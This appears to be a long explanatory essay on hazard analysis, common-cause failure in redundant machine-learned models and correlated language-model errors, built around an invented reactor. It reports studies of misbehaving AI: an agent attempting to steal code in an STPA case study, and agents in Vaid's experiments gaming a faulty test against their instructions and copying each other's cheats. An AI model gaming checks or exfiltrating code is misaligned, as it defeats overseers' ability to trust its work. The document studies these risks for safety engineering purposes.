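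Suppose the invented reactor has three more features, each sensible. A pressure controller sprays in cold water whenever the pressure passes its limit, and stops once the pressure is back below it. The circuit that releases the control rods ignores any order that lasts less than three seconds, so that an electrical glitch can't stop the plant. The backup acts only after the pressure has been over the limit for five continuous seconds.

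Now a disturbance keeps pushing the pressure up. It passes the limit, and both models order a shutdown. After two seconds the spray brings the pressure back down, and both models correctly withdraw the order. A second later the pressure passes the limit again. No order lasts three seconds, so the rods don't move, and the backup's count never reaches five. If this cycle repeats for an hour, the pressure is over the limit for 40 minutes.

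Every component has met its specification. The models would get full marks on a test that scored their answers one reading at a time.

An STPA team could find this hazard from the table entry "the order ends before the rods have moved". They would look for reasons a channel might withdraw an order early, one of which is that the pressure has fallen. The control structure would show them that the spray also acts on the pressure, and that the channels get no feedback about whether the rods have moved. A simple remedy is to keep each order on until a person resets it.

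A HAZOP team might also find this hazard by applying the guide word "less" to the duration of the order. The advantage of STPA is that its diagram also includes the spray controller.

### Leveson's objection, and the missing probabilities

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued since the early 2000s that fault trees and FMEA rest on an outdated idea of accidents as chains of events in which parts break or people make errors. She thinks many accidents in systems with a lot of software come instead from unsafe interactions between parts that are working as designed. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) make this argument against the standard safety assessment for aircraft in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*. They believe automated equipment has become too complex for that assessment, because dangerous interactions and mistakes in the requirements are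 now much harder to recognize.

The pressure example supports them. The original calculation for the invented reactor gave 10⁻⁸ accidents a year, and its only cut set at the level of whole channels was the failure of A, B and the backup. None of the three fails in this example, and adding a third channel with the same logic wouldn't help.

The usual objection to STPA is that it yields no probabilities. It can't distinguish a pressure pattern that occurs on 1 demand in 100 from one that occurs on 1 in 10 million, and a regulator with a long list of unsafe control actions needs to know which ones matter most. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, answers that expert judgment may be the best available method for unprecedented events with sparse data. That is a fair reason to leave out a number nobody has, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two expensive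 repairs.

STPA and PRA are compatible, however, because the events in a fault tree don't have to be broken parts. Once someone has found the pressure pattern, analysts can add it under an OR gate as another way for the reactor to stay running. If it occurs on 1 demand in 10,000, it contributes 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, ten thousand times the original total.

Other methods can be paired in the same way. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses HAZOP to identify hazards and fault trees to trace how component failures lead to them. For digital equipment in nuclear plants, the Electric Power Research Institute and Sandia National Laboratories have combined STPA with fault trees in a method called HAZCADS. Idaho National Laboratory includes HAZCADS in its overview of the field.

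Yes-or-no gates are still a clumsy way to represent a pressure that cycles every three seconds. A simulator might show how often the pressure hovers at its limit, but it can't show how often managers will put off a shutdown because they need the revenue. Leveson's objection therefore seems stronger as a criticism of what analysts think to put in a tree than of the tree itself.

### What trials and comparisons have found

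*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) comes closest to a fair comparison of the methods, though it did not involve machine learning. In the experiment, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart learned fault trees, FMEA and STPA in tutorials and used them to derive safety requirements for software. STPA was the most effective and fault trees the least, but STPA also took the most time. The students found all three about equally easy to understand. They were beginners, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would compare for experts who have used fault trees for twenty years.

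Aviation regulators have tested STPA on real aircraft systems. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project in which about 20 specialists from the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration, along with experts from other regulators and NASA, analyzed systems that had already been through the standard safety assessment. The participants were told which problems had appeared in service only after they finished their analysis. They found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed, and most of them believed that STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current methods.

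Keeping the known problems secret strengthened the design. But if the systems had later run into trouble, the standard analyses were bound to have missed something, and the comparison couldn't show which problems STPA would miss that standard methods catch. The findings also come largely from the participants' own surveys and evaluations, and Thomas is a co-author of the STPA handbook. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a team usually needs a facilitator with years of experience, so an ordinary company might do less well.

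There is less evidence for machine-learned systems. Rismani and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six technology companies about FMEA and STPA. The practitioners thought the methods could bring useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. Nobody in the study carried out an analysis, so these were first impressions, and only two of the 30 were engineers.

The 2023 study of the image generator compared FMEA and STPA directly. It drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who built or evaluated such systems. The lead author then applied both methods to three parts of the system, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

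| Part of the system | FMEA: failure modes | STPA: unsafe control actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its filters | 14 | 16 |

The similar totals mean little, because a failure mode and an unsafe control action are different units and the lists weren't exhaustive. For the training data, the STPA covered only four of the six control actions on its diagram. The contents of the lists are more informative. Both methods identified filters that remove too much or too little, and the deletion of new English words. Only STPA identified problems between teams, such as one group sending its filtering requirements to another too late. But the same person did both analyses from the same interviews, so the overlap isn't evidence of how far two independent analysts would agree.

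Mylius applied STPA to an AI company that does its own research with an agent it doesn't fully trust. He started from an existing outline of a safety argument for that situation. Working from a list of 18 hazards, he found causes that the outline had not made explicit. In one scenario, staff detect that the agent is trying to steal code, but delay shutting it down because of commercial pressure. The outline was not meant to be exhaustive, so a second analysis was likely to add to it. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these causes.

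He offers some evidence that the method needn't take much work. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

The simplest way to learn how much a hazard list depends on who writes it would be to have independent teams examine the same system with the same method. Neither the image-generator study nor Mylius's analysis did this.

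### Hazard analyses drafted by language models

Much of the work in these methods is filling in tables, which language models do quickly. Mylius expects structured methods to suit language models better than open-ended brainstorming does, because each step is small and a person can check it later.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that uses language models to complete parts of an STPA. The paper reports high accuracy in tests on real analyses by engineers and researchers. Such tests measure whether a model can reproduce what people wrote, not whether it can find hazards they overlooked.

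The tool described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) prevents a language model from skipping table entries. It creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. It does not guarantee that the list of controllers is complete, because the model writes that list without slots to fill. If the model omits the pressure controller, the tool creates no slots for the spray.

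Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyze itself, to see whether it would arrive at 29 safety principles they had derived for such tools. Using the same procedure, a pair of strong models recovered 26 of the principles and a weaker pair only 15, so the result depended on the models as well as the method. The scoring was rough. A program counted a principle as recovered if certain words appeared in the text, and its results agreed only moderately with those of a language model used as a judge. The researchers also report that an early jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test with the models' randomness switched off.

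The measured agreement between two hazard lists can depend heavily on how their entries are matched. An early version of the tool matched items by their identifiers, so it reported total disagreement whenever two models used different names for the same controller. The next version divided the number of words two entries share by the number of distinct words in the two entries combined, and counted a result above 0.4 as a match. A third method used another model to compare the meanings of sentences, and gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher for most kinds of entry.

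Both kinds of error are easy to produce with the shutdown model. "Channel A gives no shutdown order during a slow leak" and "the model fails to stop the reactor when coolant escapes gradually" describe the same problem but share no important words, so they score zero. "Operators switch off channel A too early" and "operators switch off channel A too late" are different hazards, but after the tool drops common words such as "off" and "too", they share three words out of five, so they score 0.6 and count as a match. The tool also divides the number of matches by the length of the longer list, so a list of 45 can never agree more than 25% with a list of 183.

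### Completeness and agreement

In each of the three methods, a team fills in a grid. The rows are components, flows or control actions, and the columns are failure modes, guide words or types of unsafe action. The team can prove that it has filled every cell, but it can't use the grid to prove that the rows are complete, because they come from its own description of the system. If the pressure controller belongs to another department and nobody includes it in the diagram, the STPA table for the invented reactor will omit the accident even though every cell is filled.

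A cell that has been filled in can also be incomplete. The table has a place for "the order ends before the rods have moved", and an analyst can fill it by writing "faulty relay" as the cause, but there is no fixed list of causes to check that answer against. Checking the results with a second method helps, but that method also relies on somebody's description of the plant.

*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. The engineers were experienced and talented, but the project wasn't producing the expected results. The auditors compared the work with SAE J3307, a 2025 standard that defines the steps and outputs of an STPA. Such an audit can expose a skipped step, but a team can follow every step and still not think of a hazard. Nuclear regulators face a similar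 limit because they mostly review applicants' analyses. The Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems* therefore concentrates on how to evaluate an analysis rather than how to perform one.

Independent teams can agree on most of the hazards they find and still miss many others. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which 60 are easy to think of and 40 are hard. Each of two teams has a 90% chance of finding any easy hazard and a 5% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each team lists 56 hazards, and about 49 of those (87%) are also on the other team's list. Together the teams miss about 37 hazards, nearly all of them hard.

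High agreement between teams shows that the method is repeatable and that the teams probably found most of the easy hazards. It is weak evidence that they found the hazards that are hard for everyone to spot, and teams with the same training and plant documents will tend to have trouble spotting the same ones. Language models from different vendors may also miss the same hazards, since they were presumably trained on much of the same text.

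Disagreement between two teams' lists is stronger evidence than agreement, because a real hazard that only one team found shows that the other team's list was incomplete. Someone has to read the entries to confirm this, since lists can also differ in wording or level of detail. Comparing a list with problems the analysts didn't know about, as the aviation project did, is a better test than comparing it with another list, but it works only for systems that have been in service long enough to have had problems.

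## Why redundant models fail together, and how to trace the shared cause

Two copies of a trained model that receive the same readings will normally give the same answer, so if one copy misses a dangerous state, the other normally will too. The original calculation for the invented reactor left this out. It multiplied 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 1,000, which is correct only if channel B is no more likely than usual to fail on a demand where channel A has failed. Engineers call the failure of two or more components from one shared cause a common-cause failure (CCF).

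### The beta factor

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to put common-cause failure into a fault tree. If each channel fails with probability p, and a share β of those failures hits both channels at once, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]².

Here βp is the probability of a shared failure, and the squared term is the probability that two separate failures coincide. In the invented reactor, p is 10⁻³, there is one demand a year, and the backup fails on 1 demand in 100:

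| β | Both channels fail, per demand | Accidents a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.05 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.9 | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |

If just 1 failure in 1,000 is shared, the accident frequency doubles. If 1 in 20 is shared (β = 0.05), it is about fifty times the original figure. Adding a third channel would cut the accident frequency by a factor of a thousand if the channels failed independently, but by less than 2% at β = 0.05.

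For identical models, β is probably much higher than 0.05. If the models are deterministic (the same input always produces the same output) and both read the same sensors, they share every mistake, and only the electronics can fail separately. If the electronics cause a tenth of each channel's failures, β is about 0.9. As that fraction shrinks, β approaches 1 and the second channel adds almost nothing. Giving each channel its own sensors helps a little, because slightly different readings may fall on opposite sides of the model's learned boundary. It helps less with a slow leak, which produces nearly the same readings in both sets of sensors.

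### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

One possible remedy is to have a second team build channel B's model from scratch. Software engineers proposed this for ordinary programs in the 1970s and called it N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the programs run at once, and the system uses the majority output. The idea came from hardware, where redundancy works well because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that this reasoning doesn't directly apply to design faults, which don't come from wear.

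Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 how programs can fail together even if their authors never speak to each other. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. It is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones. The probability that a version fails on a random demand is the average, E[θ]. On any given input, two separately written versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

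P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The variance can't be negative, so the models fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard. The state-of-knowledge correlation has the same mathematical form, but it comes from the analysts' uncertainty about one failure rate, whereas this one comes from actual differences in difficulty between inputs.

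Suppose 1% of demands on the hypothetical reactor are hard, and each separately built model fails on 10% of hard demands and never on easy ones. Each model then fails on 1 demand in 1,000, as before. But two models fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴ of demands, a hundred times more often than independence predicts. β is therefore about 0.1, even though the two teams shared nothing except the task.

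Teams that use different methods may find different inputs hard. The covariance between the two methods' difficulties then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If one method fails only on slow leaks and the other only on faulty sensor readings, they can fail together only when both problems occur at once. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using language models to write and test software, credits this more hopeful theory to Littlewood and Miller. Applying it requires someone to know which methods fail on different inputs.

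### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Before the mid-1980s, users of N-version programming mostly assumed, without testing, that the versions would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every version.

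Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the output with that of a program they had reason to trust. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But the failures clustered, and on some inputs eight versions failed together. For this problem, Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently, at the 99% confidence level.

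Their later figures allow a rough estimate of how much redundancy helped. An average version failed on 0.0007 of inputs, and an average group of three, voting by majority, failed on 0.00004, so voting cut failures by a factor of about 17. If the versions had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on at most about 3 × 0.0007², or 1.5 inputs in a million. The actual rate was more than 25 times that. Fitting a beta factor to these numbers gives roughly 0.055.

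Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the best-known proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. They argued that the students in it had programmed casually, with too little testing and no proper development process. In a UCLA experiment with six versions and a stricter process, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

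Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't test whether programs fail independently. Different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input, and many of the faults in their experiment did. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. Knight and Leveson's versions were also more reliable than those in the earlier UCLA experiment that reported failure rates, which failed on 27% of inputs, though those inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later ran 20 versions from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

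Knight and Leveson clearly won this argument, but the size of the effect remained uncertain. In the NASA experiment, the average version failed on 0.006 of inputs and the average group of three failed on 0.0002, only about twice what independence predicts. A value of β estimated from one set of programs is therefore a poor guide to the value for another.

The critics also objected to counting a group as failed when its versions gave different wrong answers, since a voter could detect the disagreement. That objection doesn't apply to the invented reactor, because two models that wrongly give no shutdown order give the same wrong answer, so a voter has no disagreement to detect.

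Testing can expose dependence between models but can't easily rule it out. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at very high reliability. If two models fail together once in a million demands, a million tests would show about one joint failure.

For decades, the cost of writing a program several times kept N-version programming mostly within safety-critical work. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the method again. An extra version is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the versions already running.

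### Errors that trained models share

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, because thousands exist and many have answered the same test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed in 60% of these cases, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

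These percentages measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, so they aren't values of β. A risk analyst needs to know how often both models are wrong. For a yes-or-no shutdown model, two wrong answers always match, so the percentage is always 100% and carries no information.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the more relevant quantity, the rate at which every model in a group fails on the same problem. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems. This would essentially never happen if the models failed independently and each got half the problems wrong. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. An error in the answer key could also look like a shared failure, because every model with the right answer would be marked wrong.

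Chen also found that correlations between pairs of models predicted an all-wrong rate of only about 2%. Even exact pairwise failure rates don't determine how often three or more models all fail together. Suppose two plants are each protected by three models and face four equally common kinds of demand. In the first plant, three of the kinds each make a different pair of models fail, and the fourth causes no failures. In the second, one kind makes all three models fail, and each of the others makes a different model fail. In both plants, each model fails on half of the demands and each pair fails together on a quarter. But all three models fail together on a quarter of demands in the second plant and never in the first. An analyst with three or more models therefore has to count the demands on which every model fails.

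Voting can be less accurate than relying on one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong tended to pick the same wrong option and could outvote the correct ones.

Averaging repeated runs of one model doesn't solve this either, because it removes the random part of the error and leaves the part that models share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. Once a model's average error on a question within each run was subtracted, the remaining errors of two of its attempts were practically uncorrelated. But different models' average errors on a question correlated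 at 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme questions.

### Which kinds of diversity helped

Buying from a second company helps less than one might hope. In Chen's tests on a mix of subjects, errors correlated at 0.53 between models from the same provider and at 0.46 between models from different ones. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. In Kim and colleagues' largest data set, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture (the basic design of the network) raised it by about 8. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. This is roughly what one would expect if the questions that good models still get wrong are mostly hard ones.

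Models from different companies may also share an origin. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* explains that different company names are weak evidence of independence because companies train on overlapping public text, adapt the same base models, and check their products on the same tests. It cites an experiment in which mixing models reduced correlated failures but gave less than half the reliability gain expected if the models had failed independently. In that experiment, the choice of models mattered far more than the choice of programming language or prompt.

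Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared the models in two ways. Semantic distance measures how far two answers differ in meaning. Compression distance measures how little one text helps a compression program to shorten the other. If C(x) is the compressed length of a text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance is

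[C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}] / max{C(x), C(y)}.

Compression can measure how similar two models' outputs are. If two texts compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,600 bytes together, the distance between them is 0.6. Tieman and Markou adjusted this distance for the mix of characters in the texts, then compared it with the models' errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. Their score for shared errors, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.167 for the pairs of models with the most similar text patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. Semantic distance made almost no difference to the score (0.141 versus 0.139), so two models that seem to say different things may still fail together.

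This could be a useful screening test, but the association is weak (a rank correlation of about −0.2 after adjustment for accuracy and meaning), and nobody made the models more diverse to see whether their shared errors fell. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) provides a different kind of support for choosing models for their independence. A program that learned how to combine 15 models' probability estimates gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and individual accuracy explained almost none of the variation in weight.

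### What two channels can share

Studies of language models say little about labels or sensors, which may be the largest shared causes in a reactor. These are some of the ways in which both channels could miss the same demand:

| Shared item | How both channels fail | What would break the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | The plant's records contain no slow leaks | Records from other plants, or separately simulated faults |
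| Labels | The old protection system's decisions mark slow leaks as "safe" | Labels from a physical calculation |
| Architecture | Both models use only the last 10 readings, too few to show a slow leak | A design with a longer memory |
| Base model | Both developers adapt the same purchased model and inherit its defect | A model with a separate origin |
| Sensors | A blocked pressure line shows both models a healthy reactor | Sensors that measure something else |

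Removing one cause of failure that redundant models share leaves the others in place. If the training labels wrongly mark slow leaks as safe, two models with different architectures will both learn that error. Using different models also doesn't help when they all receive the same false sensor reading and it looks normal.

The backup may also share the sensors. Suppose that on 1 demand in 100,000, a blocked line prevents both channels and the backup from detecting the danger. This blockage is a cut set with a single member, and it contributes 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, as much as two identical models with β = 1. We can't multiply by the backup's 1 in 100 failure probability here, because the same blockage makes the backup fail.

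*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a failure cause from the coupling factor that lets it reach several components, which helps in tracing a shared cause. The lack of slow leaks in the records is a failure cause, and the use of the same records for both models is a coupling factor. Engineers can run both models on the same simulated demands, collect the ones that both miss, and retrain one model with a single shared item changed. If the joint misses disappear, that item was probably the coupling factor. This works only for demands that the simulator can produce, so if it can't simulate slow leaks, the test won't reveal the joint failure they cause.

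### Idaho National Laboratory's method

Many American reactors still have analog safety systems, partly because owners have found it hard to convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that one software fault won't disable every channel of a digital replacement. Bao and colleagues quantify the risk of such a fault using a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed. Their main example is a digital system with four redundant divisions that triggers reactor shutdown. It has eight processors that pass on trip signals and sixteen that vote on them.

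*An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2021) describes a seven-step hazard analysis that combines a fault tree with STPA. Analysts gather the design documents, draw a fault tree for the hardware, and use STPA to find unsafe commands the software could give. They add the relevant commands to the tree as software failures, then add a common-cause event for each group of identical components. Finally, they look for cut sets with few events and for ways to remove their causes.

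STPA normally leaves redundancy out of its diagram until the last stage, so Bao and colleagues draw the diagram in layers. The layers show three ways the sixteen voting processors could fail together: two in one rack, four in one division, or all sixteen.

The next stage estimates how often the software fails. The researchers had very little test data, so they assumed that software failures come from human errors during development, such as a design mistake that reviewers miss. They estimated the chance of such errors with methods for studying human reliability, combined the estimates in a network of conditional probabilities, and scaled the result against similar existing software. This gave each processor a software failure probability of 1.871 × 10⁻⁴ per demand, which is a prediction based on the quality of the development process rather than a count of failures.

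Bao and colleagues split that figure into shared and separate failures using a modified beta factor, with one β for each group a component belongs to. They score eight defenses, including diversity, testing and safety culture, then add up the points and divide by 100,000. For software failures, this gives β = 0.429 for the group of all eight signal processors and 0.568 for the pair within one division. The remaining 0.3% of each processor's software failures affect that processor alone.

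The earlier paper started from the same 1.871 × 10⁻⁴ but treated 83% of it as individual failures. Its estimate for all eight processors failing together was 8.5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ a year later. The estimate rose nearly tenfold because the researchers had replaced a scoring table for hardware with one they had adapted for software, not because the software had become more prone to shared failure. They describe the adaptation as preliminary.

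The last stage puts the new trees into a risk model of a generic reactor:

| | Original system | New digital system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown system fails on a demand | 4.288 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.270 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Core damage a year, after a general plant disturbance | 1.073 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.769 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Core damage a year, after a small loss of coolant | 7.784 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.509 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Core damage a year, after a medium loss of coolant | 6.279 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.984 × 10⁻⁷ |

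The core damage figures also include an improved system for starting the emergency cooling. Digital control looks safer here, but much of the gain in the shutdown system has little to do with software. A shared failure of the two trip breakers contributed most to the original system's failures, according to the cut sets in *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). That breaker failure is not among the main contributors for the new system, where about 95% of failures come from control rods that fail to drop.

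No software failure appears among those main contributors, and the system's total stayed at 1.270 × 10⁻⁶ when the estimate of shared software failure rose nearly tenfold. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the redundant design and reliable components. Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because a shared software failure disables all eight processors. The published cut sets imply that operators fail to trip the reactor by hand on about 1 demand in 100. If the operators were the only backup to the processors, this event would add about 8 × 10⁻⁷ and raise the total by almost two-thirds. Either the tree includes another protection that the software can't disable, or it understates the effects of software failure.

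A pilot study with a simpler assumption got a different answer. In *Lessons Learned in PRA Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, Rolland and Schneider (2022) modeled a digital system that starts a plant's emergency generator and connects equipment to it in the right order. They represented software failure as a single event that fails the whole system, and that event contributed significantly to the risk. They considered this assumption too pessimistic and hoped the Idaho work would provide something more realistic. The systems in the two studies do different jobs, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but software's contribution to the calculated risk clearly depends on where the analysts put it in the tree.

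We can't yet use operating experience to decide between them. Of 178 software-related events that Liu and colleagues found in an industry database, 109 had no known cause. The records also often omit how many devices were in use and how many demands they faced, so we can't calculate failure rates from them.

### What carries over to trained models

The hazard analysis carries over fairly well to trained models, because it identifies which components are alike and what would follow if they all failed. Analysts would have to add data, labels and base models to the list of things components can share. The plant-level stage needs no change, because it starts from the absence of a shutdown order, whatever the cause.

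The software probabilities are much harder to transfer. Human error in development is a reasonable starting point for estimating them when people wrote the program's rules. Labeling errors and badly chosen objectives are human errors too, but nobody can reliably calculate the rate of wrong outputs from the number of such errors. A model can also learn a spurious feature even when everyone followed the procedure. The scaling step needs a population of similar systems with known failure rates, which doesn't exist for reactor shutdown models.

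The modified beta factor is still useful for comparing designs, even with invented numbers. Suppose that 60% of a channel's failures come from defects in its particular model, 30% from labels that every model shares, and 10% from its own electronics. With two copies of one model, β is 0.9 and the accident frequency is 9 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Two more copies of the same model leave it there. If the two new channels run a different model with the same labels, all four fail with probability

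0.3 × 10⁻³ + (0.6 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴,

which gives about 3 × 10⁻⁶ accidents a year. A second model has reduced the risk by a factor of three, and almost all of what remains comes from the labels. A third model would be a waste of money unless someone relabeled the data.

One practical advantage of trained models is that developers can run two of them on thousands of simulated demands and count the demands on which both fail. This count is better evidence than a score for safety culture.

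### Shared causes and failures that spread

Two components can also fail together because one makes the other fail. Liu and colleagues distinguish a common-cause failure of redundant digital channels from a single digital failure that affects several plant functions. They say analysts should usually model the second kind as an explicit dependency. The distinction matters more for AI agents, which can read and copy each other's work.

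Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, observed both a shared cause of failure and the spread of failure between agents in the same kind of task. Agents received programming problems in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to satisfy the faulty test. In teams, each agent could also open a record of its teammates' submissions.

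About 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, although the record was still empty, so they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced much of this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone but received that sentence, 30 cheated. Of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive the sentence, 4 cheated. Every agent in a team received the same sentence, so it was a common cause of their cheating.

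Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the code of six neighbors, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of copying than this comparison, because neighbors in a network also tend to see other things in common. Seeing six honest teammates fail, for instance, made 14% of agents cheat.

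You can't tell which mechanism is at work from the number of joint failures. If one agent cheats on 4% of tasks and a second copies it 94% of the time, both cheat on about 3.8% of tasks. A beta factor of 0.94 gives the same result for two agents that never see each other's work. But the two mechanisms need different remedies, because removing the sentence about acceptance would do little once agents had started copying, and hiding the record wouldn't change the sentence's effect. A fixed beta factor also can't represent a failure that reaches more agents in every round.

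Checking each agent's work doesn't necessarily stop the spread. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Using different models might work better. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But every agent in the 256-agent networks ran the same OpenAI model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few agents like that would have slowed the cheating. Cheating also depended heavily on the task. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem.

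In the invented reactor, one channel's errors can spread to the other over time through retraining, even though neither channel sees the other's output while running. If the developers retrain channel B on plant records that use channel A's decisions as labels, B will learn to miss whatever A missed, and separating the channels' wiring won't prevent it.

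## Finding unanticipated failures through testing and operation

Running two models on simulated demands reveals a joint failure only if some of those demands make both models fail. Such demands are rare in a good system, and testers can't deliberately include ones that nobody has thought of. They can instead have a program search for them, or watch the system in service and study whatever goes wrong.

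### Searching for the likeliest failure

Random simulation can reveal unlisted failures, but in most runs nothing fails. Adaptive stress testing replaces the random choices with a search for failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that issues instructions to pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

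The method needs a simulator, a set E of states that count as failure, and a probability model of the disturbances, such as turns by the other pilot. If the simulator is in state sₜ at step t, a disturbance xₜ has probability density p(xₜ | sₜ). The search looks for the sequence of disturbances that

maximizes Π p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to the final state being in E.

Likelihood matters because almost any system fails if conditions are bad enough. For example, an oncoming car can always cause a collision by swerving at the last moment, and a list of such collisions would not be useful.

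Lee and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize its score, to choose the disturbances. Each step adds log p(xₜ | sₜ) to the score, so unlikely disturbances lower it. At the end, a run that reached a failure gets a bonus, and any other run loses d points, where d is the "miss distance" (for aircraft, how close they came). Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the highest-scoring run is the most likely failure.

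Suppose the invented reactor can fail through either of two ten-step sequences. The first has a violent pressure jump with probability 10⁻⁸ and nine ordinary steps with probability 0.5 each, so its probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The second has ten mildly unusual steps with probability 0.1 each, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁰. The search should rank the second higher because it is about five times as likely, even though it includes no dramatic event.

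The algorithm is a form of Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Reset the simulator to its starting state.
2. Move down the tree of disturbances tried so far. At each point, either try a new random disturbance or choose the old one with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n). Q is the average score that followed that disturbance, N is the number of visits to this point, n is the number of times the search has chosen the disturbance, and c sets how strongly the search favors neglected options.
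3. On reaching a point that isn't in the tree, add it and finish the run with random disturbances.
4. Update Q along the path, and save the path if its score is the best so far.
5. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.
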